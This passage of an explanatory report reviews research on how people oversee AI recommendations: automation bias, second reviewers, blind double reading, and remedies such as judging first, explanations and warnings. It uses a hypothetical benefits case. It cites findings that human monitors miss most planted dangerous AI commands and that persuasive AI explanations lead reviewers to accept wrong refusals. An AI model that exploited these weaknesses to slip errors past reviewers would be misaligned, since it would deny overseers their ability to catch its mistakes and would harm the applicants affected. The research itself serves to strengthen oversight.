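Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. Doctors do both. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those with only the usual reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians could have improved their scores by copying its answers. They may have dismissed correct suggestions, or never received them because they asked poor questions. Goh and colleagues did not test which explanation was right.

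*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) gives more evidence about the cause. The experiment varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Seeing the history improved their diagnoses, but seeing the predictions did not consistently do so. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own reading of the image. They also didn't account for the overlap between the two, which were based on the same image.

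Brandt's case shows why overlap matters. Suppose the rest of his file leaves Hallam evenly divided about whether he can do seated work, and the tick next to "fit for light duties" makes it three times as likely that he can as that he can't. She should then be 75 per cent sure that he can. If the model recommends a refusal only because of the same tick, its recommendation is no new evidence. But if she treats it as separate evidence of equal strength, she multiplies the odds by three again, gets nine to one and feels 90 per cent sure. A reviewer who generally underrates the model can still make this mistake.

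Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can overcome these mistakes, cases should usually go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Applied more widely, that conclusion would rule out most review queues, although reading an X-ray is a narrower task than making a decision about benefits.

Telling reviewers to be more suspicious reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. If Hallam misses 40 of the model's 100 wrong recommendations instead of 60, she loses the whole gain if she also overturns 20 more of the 900 right ones (2.2 per cent). She needs to get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and general distrust doesn't help with that.

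People and AI can nevertheless do well together overall. Bono (2025) reports in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* that security analysts who worked with an AI agent were 77 per cent more accurate in judging suspicious emails than analysts without it. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, which Sánchez describes, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Neither result measures how often reviewers missed the AI's errors. An accurate system can improve overall results even if people catch few of its errors, as the aid did in the flight simulator.

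### Why the results differ

Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They argue that over-trust and limited attention don't fully explain automation bias, and that it also depends on professional expertise, knowledge of AI and how much work it takes to verify an answer. The experiments here suggest that how often the AI is wrong and whether the reviewer has information of their own matter too.

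| Study | How often the advice was wrong | What people could check it against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 images | The image | Most readers gave wrong ratings |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | The case description and reference sources | Less accurate than with error-free advice |
| Goulas and colleagues | Always | A list of right and wrong answers | Teachers removed about half the error |
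| Vinas and colleagues | The classification was worthless | Recoveries of earlier patients | Most physicians didn't learn from them |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Some scores, because of a fault | The phone call and family records | Staff followed wrong scores less often |

**How often the AI errs.** Experiments with a few dozen participants need many AI errors, but real systems usually make fewer. This difference can bias the results in either direction. Frequent errors give people a chance to become suspicious, so reviewers of a more accurate system might miss a larger share. On the other hand, experimenters often choose flagrant or misleading errors that a real system would seldom make. If the most experienced group of radiologists kept the same error rates while only 50 of 1,000 suggestions were wrong, they would give wrong ratings to about 27 of those 50 images and about 168 of the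 950 with correct suggestions, so their main problem would be too little trust in the AI.

**Expertise.** Experience helped the radiologists considerably, but even the best group misread more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments made the same mistakes as the general public. The teachers' extra deference to a harsh AI was clearest among those who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. The Transmitter mentions a study of 50 mammography readers in which the six most skilled became worse at finding difficult cancers when they used a detection tool.

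What the expert knows probably matters. A radiologist can know a lot about tumours without knowing which ones a certain program overlooks. Hallam's two hundred forms from the same clinic are useful because she learned from them about a specific weakness in the evidence.

Such skills may also fade. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland who used AI to help find bowel growths that can turn into cancer. They found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. This is early evidence, because the patients may have differed between the two periods, but it suggests that reviewers who are good at catching errors when a system is introduced may become worse at it.

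**Independent information.** The child-welfare staff had spoken to the caller, so they had something to compare with the score. The physicians who treated invented patients had only a label and a series of outcomes. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, clinical history was more reliably useful than the AI's prediction. This supports the argument that a person is most valuable when she has information the model lacks. An agency therefore makes its reviewers less effective if it stops them from taking calls and shows them only the file the model used.

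Sánchez proposes that AI helps most where people can easily check its output. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, the radiologist can check it in seconds, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The hypothesis fits the good results from breast screening and the poor ones from written cases. But nobody has tested it directly, and it doesn't explain why the teachers left in errors they could have found by counting to five.

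A benefits recommendation is somewhere in between. If the model cites a medical report on page 12, Hallam can check whether that report supports a refusal. But the summary doesn't mention the specialist's report on page 31. To find it, she has to read the whole file, which takes the 21 minutes the model was supposed to save.

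## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

Hallam may not have 21 minutes to spare. If she skips page 31 and approves the refusal, Pereira, as second reviewer, may still find the specialist's report. The closest evidence on how often this works comes from pairs of people watching automated equipment, nurses checking each other's drug doses and radiologists reading the same mammograms.

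### Two people watching one machine

In one experiment from Skitka's flight-simulator research, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and also had 75 multiplication problems to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

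Skitka and colleagues (2000) report in *Automation bias and errors* that the students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a co-pilot made no significant difference to either figure.

If two people each miss 31 per cent of the unannounced events and their misses are unrelated, they should both miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time, or an average of 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each kind, a benefit that large would probably have shown up, though a small one might not. The co-pilots were at some disadvantage, since they were busy with arithmetic and could change the outcome only by speaking up.

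One possible cause is social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a task when other people share it. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. But the flight simulator did not record how often each student checked the instruments, so we can't tell whether the pairs were loafing.

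Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, did record this. Their 36 participants, almost all students, ran a simulated chemical plant in which software diagnosed the state of 144 reaction chambers, one after another. Participants could check each diagnosis by opening two readings. One group worked alone. The researchers told the other group that a partner at the next workstation shared the job, and that only the pair's joint result would count.

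| | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 |
| One person in a pair | 85 |
| At least one person in a pair | 125 |
| Two people who each check as much as someone working alone | 137 (calculated) |

The last row assumes that the partners independently choose which diagnoses to check. On that assumption, loafing eliminated about half of the pairs' potential gain. The remaining gain, from 112 to 125, was not statistically significant. The software never made a mistake in this experiment, so the figures are the number of checks, not the number of errors caught.

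Cymek's later paper, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), did include failures. People who shared the task and expected feedback only on the team's result found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), which reported an experiment with 46 participants, had already found that expecting individual feedback reduced loafing.

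Whether loafing cancels the benefit of a second reviewer depends on how good one reviewer is alone. Suppose each member of a pair catches a quarter fewer errors than they would alone, and their misses are unrelated. If a lone reviewer catches 90 per cent of errors, each partner catches 67.5 per cent and the pair catches 89 per cent, slightly less than one person alone. If a lone reviewer catches 40 per cent, each partner catches 30 per cent and the pair catches 51 per cent. A second approval can still help when the first reviewer is weak, like Hallam, who caught 40 per cent in the first example, even if both reviewers make less effort.

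Hallam and Pereira decide one after the other, and the audit log records who approved what, so they are more identifiable than Cymek's participants were. But if nobody ever tells Pereira which errors he missed, he may have little more reason to read closely than those participants had.

There is little research outside the laboratory tasks of Cymek's group. McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found only nine quantitative studies outside health care. None found that two people detected errors better than one, but four involved proofreading or visual search, and most of the nine were only of fair quality.

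Whether two reviewers check independently or together also seems to matter. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to find misrouted trains. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Everyone had a partner, so the experiment doesn't show how much either kind of pair gained over one person working alone.

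### Nurses checking each other's doses

Children's hospitals have long required a second nurse to check many drugs before a patient receives them. Westbrook and colleagues tested the practice in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Another team member then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors, without knowing which doses a second nurse had checked.

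The researchers separated independent checks from primed ones, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second. For example, a nurse who holds up a syringe and says "five millilitres, right?" has primed her colleague. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
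| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses followed the rule more than nine times out of ten, but double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the margin of uncertainty ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher, so the study doesn't prove that primed checks are useless. It included only 36 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about those.

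Where a double check was optional, nurses asked for one on 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for these. A nurse who asks for help may have a specific doubt and tell her colleague what to look for. But careful nurses, who would make fewer mistakes anyway, may also ask more often. Because the nurses chose when to ask, the study can't separate these explanations.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs during practice emergencies that could still have been caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses mentioned the incorrect step to each other during the check but didn't recognise it as wrong. People under less time pressure might do better, but mentioning a step doesn't ensure that anyone evaluates it.

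*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 review, describes an independent check in which the second nurse compares the original order with the prepared drug before looking at her colleague's verification. For Pereira, this would mean starting with Brandt's medical reports rather than Hallam's notes. The review also repeats the view of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, that two people working independently are unlikely to make the same mistake. That is too optimistic if the order itself is confusing, because the same wording can mislead both people.

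The double checks Westbrook's team observed took an average of 6.4 minutes each, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Making the checks independent would take at least that much time, and probably more.

### Mammograms read twice

Many European screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. Some let the second reader see the first reader's verdict and others hide it, so researchers can compare the two methods on real patients.

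*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of a Dutch screening programme that called a woman back for tests if either reader was suspicious. The programme found 83 per cent of cancers when second readers could not see the first verdict, compared with 76 per cent when they could. But false alarms also rose, from 2.2 to 2.6 per cent of screenings.

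Under the Dutch rule, a woman got the all-clear only if both readers agreed. A second approval for benefit refusals works the same way, since the agency would refuse Brandt only if Hallam and Pereira both approved the refusal. The Dutch programme switched methods every month, so differences between clinics are unlikely to explain the result.

Cooper and colleagues' own results are less clear. They analysed screenings of 1,119,191 women in England, where a third reader or a group settles disagreements. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader wanted further tests, the second agreed 74.7 per cent of the time if they could see the first reader's verdict and 69.8 per cent if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, the second asked for tests in about 2.3 per cent of cases either way.

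The English readers thus seem to have copied some of each other's decisions to recall patients, but not their decisions to clear them. Hiding the first reader's verdict made no difference to the share of cancers found, about 82.5 per cent with both methods. Hiding it was associated with slightly fewer unnecessary recalls, probably because more doubtful cases went to arbitration.

The English comparison is much larger than the Dutch one but weaker. Most English centres used only one method, so staff or patients may have differed between the two methods. Even first readers, who have no earlier verdict to copy, recalled fewer women when the second reader couldn't see their verdict. The English data therefore don't outweigh the Dutch finding that hiding the verdict can help second readers find cancers.

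The two readings are still related even when the second reader can't see the first verdict. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen et al., 2018) examined 99,013 Dutch mammograms read this way. The first readers found 616 cancers. The second readers found another 82, but they also recalled 612 more women.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the readers' misses overlapped. If the two readings together found 83 per cent of all cancers, as in the earlier Dutch study, there were about 841 cancers, and the first readers missed 225. The second readers caught 82 of those, or 36 per cent. If they were as good as the first readers, they would have caught 73 per cent of all cancers, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two groups' misses. Some cancers are hard to see, so a second reader who hasn't seen the first reader's result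 catches only about half as many of the missed ones as her general skill would suggest.

### When AI replaced most second readings

MASAI, the Swedish trial mentioned earlier in which radiologists with AI support found more cancers, tested whether most mammograms need a second human reader if AI supports the first. It randomly assigned women to standard double reading or reading with AI support. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an early safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), describes the methods. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of them at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the scores. They first read each image without marks, then saw marks on suspicious areas of the riskier mammograms.

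In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) counted 61,248 readings with AI support and 109,692 without it, a 44% reduction.

The main question was whether more cancers would be missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The paper reports the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings or within two years of the last one.

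| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI support. That difference could be due to chance, and the true rate might be as much as 18 per cent higher. The AI-supported method still passed, because the trial accepted a rate up to 20 per cent higher. The method also found a significantly larger share of the cancers.

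MASAI therefore shows that having a second person read every case is not always the best use of a second reader, but it doesn't show that the second reader adds nothing. No group in the trial had a single reader without AI, or two readers with AI for every woman, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from the effect of removing a person. In the AI group, two radiologists still read the mammograms most likely to show cancer. The second reader in both groups could see the first reader's verdict, so the trial did not compare AI-supported reading with blind double reading.

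A benefits agency that copied this idea, sending only doubtful recommendations to a second reviewer, could miss mistakes in cases the model rated as safe. In earlier studies of the same AI, cited by Lång and colleagues, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found by screening had the top score, but only 45 per cent of interval cancers did. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of those interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. If the model in Brandt's case overlooks page 31 and recommends refusal with high confidence, only Hallam would review the case.

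MASAI also differs from Brandt's case because its AI was an additional examiner of the same image the radiologist examined. Brandt's model made the recommendation that the reviewers are supposed to check, so it can't also be their independent second opinion, though a different system might be. In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not know the AI's result, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers in that trial as two radiologists.

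### Two mistakes at Citibank

In August 2020, Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it sent them almost $900 million of its own money. Judge Jesse Furman's February 2021 ruling in Manhattan federal court describes how three people missed the error.

Citibank's software could make the interest payment only if staff entered it as a repayment of the whole loan and redirected the principal to an internal account, which meant entering that account in three fields. A contractor in India filled in only one. A colleague checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in the United States gave the final approval, noting that the principal was going to the internal account. All three believed that one field was enough, though the bank's manual said otherwise. The software warned that money would leave the bank but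 did not give the amount, and they were expecting to send the interest.

Some of the lenders refused to return about $500 million to Citibank. Furman ruled that they could keep it, but an appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022.

This could happen without any of the three being lazy, because each could compare the screen with what he believed about the software and correctly conclude that the two matched. A fourth person with the same belief would not have helped. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan that if loafing makes people about 15 per cent less reliable with each person added, teams of two or three are still better than one person, but larger teams eventually become worse.

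Citibank made a far bigger mistake in April 2024, though it lost no money. According to a Financial Times report of February 2025, the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. An employee used a rarely needed backup screen and failed to delete the 15 zeros already in its amount field. A second employee checked the payment and missed the error too. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances an hour and a half after the payment went through, and the bank reversed the payment hours later.

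The third employee, unlike the first two, was looking at a balance, and a balance that is $81 trillion out looks wrong even to somebody who has never seen the payment screen. Seeing the balance made the difference, rather than being the third to check, since the third check of the Revlon payment failed. The 2024 check also came after the error had gone through, and it was in time only because the money had not left the bank. A similar check the morning after the Revlon payment would have found the error, but the money would already have been gone.

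### Two approvals of one recommendation

In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the testers missed 86.4 per cent. If a second tester with the same miss rate had reviewed every command, the correlation formula, m² + r m(1 − m), gives the share that both would have missed:

| Correlation between their misses | Both miss | At least one catches it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.6% | 25.4% |
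| 0.25 | 77.6% | 22.4% |
| 0.5 | 80.5% | 19.5% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 13.6% |

Even if two reviewers' misses were unrelated, and each missed 86 per cent of dangerous commands, about three quarters of those commands would still get both approvals. Stopping half of them would take five such reviewers, and matching the automated check would take about 15. An organisation would stop more dangerous commands by cutting a single reviewer's miss rate to 70 per cent than by adding a second reviewer who misses 86 per cent.

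Two reviewers' misses are probably correlated if both people see the same recommendation. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 100 applicants, and in 50 of these cases its summary leaves out the decisive document. Hallam and Pereira each miss 90 per cent of those 50 errors and 30 per cent of the rest, or 60 per cent overall. Even if they never speak to each other, both will miss about 45 of the 100 errors (40.5 with a misleading summary and 4.5 without). If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 36.

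Now suppose Pereira works from the original file without the summary. He still misses 60 per cent, but his misses no longer cluster in the cases where the summary misled Hallam. The number that both miss falls to 36, so the agency prevents nine more wrong refusals just by changing what he sees. In practice he would also need more time.

The database can confirm that two different people approved the same version, but both may have evaluated only the model's account of the file. If so, their agreement shows that the account is persuasive, but a wrong account can also be persuasive. In the trial where analysts chose their AI agent's preferred method 86 per cent of the time, two analysts with the same agent could be expected to both choose that method in about 74 per cent of decisions (0.86 × 0.86), even if the agent's preference had been set by a coin flip. A manager who saw both reports might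 take the analysts' agreement as confirmation that the method was right.

### When a second approval is likely to help

A second reviewer should form a judgment before seeing the first one's. The Dutch mammography results and the rail experiment both support this. The nursing study found that it rarely happens when the rule only requires a second check, so the software has to enforce it. In a benefits agency, Pereira's screen should hide the model's recommendation as well as Hallam's decision, or both reviewers will still have seen the same persuasive opinion.

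Blind judgment doesn't help with errors that are hard for everyone to catch, so the second reviewer also needs different information or a different role. Suppose half of the model's 100 wrong refusals result from misread medical evidence and half from misread work histories. Hallam checks only the work histories and Pereira only the medical evidence, and each catches 80 per cent of the errors in their own half. Each misses 60 of the 100, as before, but together they miss only 20. Their misses are negatively correlated, because one tends to catch what the other misses.

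When the work is split like this, nobody else is looking for the medical errors that Pereira misses, and an error that is neither medical nor about work gets through unless somebody has the job of reading the whole file. The agency also needs reviewers who are good at their half. If Pereira has no medical training, he may catch fewer than 80 per cent of the medical errors.

Finally, each person should have a named duty and hear how well they performed it. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant Systems Influences on Performance*, gave people a routine error-checking task and found that a backup can either strengthen or obscure their sense of accountability, depending on how the system is set up. Accountability could make people more accurate and lead them to spend more time on the task. "Approve the refusal" is a poor description of Pereira's duty, because Hallam has the same one and each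 can rely on the other. "State whether the medical reports support the claim that Brandt can do seated work, and cite the pages" is better, because Pereira has to open the reports to answer. If he overlooks page 31, the agency can later show him what he missed.

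## Can review be designed so that people keep checking?

Some researchers regard rubber-stamping mainly as a design fault that an organisation can fix, with a test to see whether the fix worked. One way to keep Pereira checking is to ask him a question that he can answer only from the medical reports.

Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, consider doctors' vigilance unreliable and suggest design strategies to strengthen it. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen. They say effective oversight requires knowledge of the system, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene, conditions much like those the EDPS adopted. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, also wants proof that review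 works, and regards an untested review step as only a signature.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

One popular remedy is to hide the recommendation at first. Hallam reads Brandt's file, records "award" or "refuse", and only then sees the model's recommendation, when she can still change her decision. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique, because she can't finish the task without thinking about it. It should keep the recommendation from influencing how she reads the file, and if her decision differs from it, she has a specific reason to look again.

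Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two others on 199 online workers. For each photographed meal, the workers had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates. In one design, workers chose before seeing the suggestion. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The table pools the three designs and compares them with screens that showed the suggestion at once.

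| | Suggestion shown at once | Three forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but workers without AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Over all meals, forcing made no significant difference. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than making people wait.

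Workers who trusted the AI and liked using the system tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. So if an agency lets its staff vote on a new review screen, they may choose the one that leads them to miss the most errors.

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of showing the AI's answer first. In the study, 153 primary care doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some made their own diagnosis and then saw the AI's, while others saw the AI's first and later reconsidered with it hidden. Xu and colleagues called a doctor deferential if she never made a correct diagnosis when the AI's was wrong. Among doctors who got a written explanation, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Xu describes the effect as a form of automation bias in *The Persuasively Misinformed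 Patient*, an article by Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The 19-point difference is weaker evidence than it sounds. The experiment had eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 doctors in each, so the difference amounts to three or four people. The measure is also crude, because each doctor saw only two or three wrong AI answers. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right in only 11.5 per cent of cases. At that rate, someone who ignored the AI would still get two such cases wrong 78 per cent of the time and could count as deferential. The doctors' final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

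### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

A study published in November 2026 is more discouraging. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eleven were experienced doctors, 19 were residents, who practise under supervision, and 18 were final-year medical students.

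The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had scripted its answers to get worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, as an extra sign of error.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave their own answer and said how confident they were. Then they saw the AI's answer, and could replay the recording and change their minds.

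Overall accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so physicians were right exactly when they rejected the AI's answer. Those who had judged first were right 52 per cent of the time, little better than chance, compared with 65 per cent for those who had seen the AI's answer first. The two groups therefore missed 48 and 35 per cent of the AI's errors.

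Few physicians realised that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48, three from each group, said so without prompting, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

Judging first gave the physicians sound opinions of their own. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but after seeing the AI's, they abandoned many of their correct answers. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led the physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their initial answers had dropped significantly by the third block, while their trust in the system did not drop significantly until the fourth.

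The study has clear limits. The physicians had no patient to examine and no other test results, and few real systems fall from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. The gap between the two groups in the last block is also uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 27 points against judging first to 2 points in its favour. The study is good evidence that judging first does not solve the problem, but much weaker evidence that it does harm.

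### Why the results differ

None of the three experiments found that judging first made people more accurate overall. Their results differ for cases where the AI was wrong, most likely because people could settle a disagreement more easily in some experiments than in others.

In the meal experiment, a worker who had already picked the ingredient that the AI overlooked could look at the photograph again and confirm it was there. A physician who heard a murmur could replay the recording, but the sound would be just as ambiguous, and their judgement would still conflict with the output of a supposedly 96 per cent accurate system. The order may also have mattered because physicians who judged first received the AI's conflicting assessment just before their final answer, whereas the others heard the heart last.

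Brandt's file can resemble either task, depending on what Hallam has to write down. If she records only "award" as her first decision, she has little to weigh against the model's refusal when it appears an instant later. Writing "award: can't sit for more than twenty minutes, page 31" gives her a page to go back to. An agency that uses this remedy should therefore ask for the decision and the evidence together, although none of these experiments tested that.

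First decisions are also useful to the agency. Suppose each case has two possible outcomes, and reviewers working alone are right 80 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to the model's. They will disagree with a model that is 90 per cent accurate in 26 per cent of cases. If a faulty update makes the model wrong every time, disagreement rises to 80 per cent. A manager watching that figure could notice the fault within a day, even if every final decision followed the model, provided the software keeps the first decisions too. Schlicker and colleagues similarly think that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a failing system.

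### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

Many systems explain their recommendations, on the theory that a reviewer who sees the reasoning can find the flaw in it. Hallam would read why the model recommends refusing Brandt and notice that the reasoning leaves out Brandt's specialist.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this with 228 people who screened 48 proposals. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier version of the paper, describes them as 72 experts and 156 community screeners and identifies the AI as GPT-4. One group worked without AI, a second saw only the AI's recommendations, and a third also saw its written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI were 19 per cent more likely than those without it to make the decision it recommended, especially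 when it recommended rejection.

Compared with bare recommendations, the written reasons made people follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade-press report on a newer version of the paper, Wright (2026) adds that the reasons led people to accept wrong rejections, meaning rejections of ideas that an expert panel would have advanced. People seem to have relied on a plausible paragraph instead of checking. Wrong rejections are the more worrying kind of error for a benefits agency, because they correspond to wrongly refusing someone benefits.

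Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern among 623 members of the public, who tried to tell skin cancer from harmless moles.

| Change in accuracy | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer and confidence score | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

On these figures, the written explanation produces the higher overall accuracy if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 42 per cent of cases. An agency that compared only overall accuracy would probably adopt the written explanation, and its reviewers would then miss more of the AI's errors. The primary care doctors in the same study lost almost no accuracy when the AI was wrong, with or without explanations, but their unaided accuracy was so low that it had little room to fall.

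Explanations can work better if they make the answer easier to check. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes experiments in which people solved mazes with help from an AI. Simple explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, but complex ones made no difference. People can see at a glance whether a highlighted path runs into a wall, but following turn-by-turn directions takes about as much work as solving the maze. A review of about 50 papers by Microsoft (2024) also lists explanations designed for verification among the measures that help reduce over-reliance.

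Explanations may bring only modest gains, even when they suit the expert. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 82.7 per cent with explanations and 79.9 per cent with the AI's answer alone. The explanations helped 34 of them, but 20 did worse.

In Brandt's case, a list of every medical document in the file, showing which ones the model had used, would lead Hallam to page 31. The specialist's report would appear as unused, and she could open it in a few seconds. A paragraph on why Brandt can do seated work wouldn't lead her there, and neither would a link to the passage the model relied on. The software should build the list from the file, because a model that missed the report might also leave it off a list it wrote.

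### Warnings on particular cases

A warning on a particular case could direct Hallam to the files most likely to be wrong, while a general notice that the model makes mistakes doesn't help her decide which of her forty files to doubt.

The team that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to physicians in Pakistan later tested such a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-two physicians with training in AI evaluated six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three language models.

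Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was to turn red when the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and green only when the average reached 100 per cent. The planned raters were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of the three had also made the recommendations, so the check was not fully independent.

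This is the best trial result for any of the remedies here, but the physicians got the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which helped. The score also covers all six cases and doesn't give a miss rate for the three with errors.

The biggest difference from an ordinary queue is that half of the recommendations were seriously wrong. Suppose a warning light comes on for 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of right ones. Its usefulness then depends on how common errors are:

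| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

In the last row, Hallam would learn that a red light is nearly always a false alarm, as the staff in Brandwine's emergency room did. The agency could make the criteria for a warning stricter, but more errors would then go unflagged.

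Reviewers may also take the absence of a warning as permission to skim. In the middle row, 20 wrong recommendations have no warning. If Hallam approved every unflagged case without reading it and caught nine tenths of the flagged errors, she would miss 28 of the 100 errors, still far fewer than the 60 she missed in the first example. But this assumes that the warning software spots 80 per cent of errors. If it works from the same summary that left out page 31, it will probably miss that error too.

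### Coarser signals

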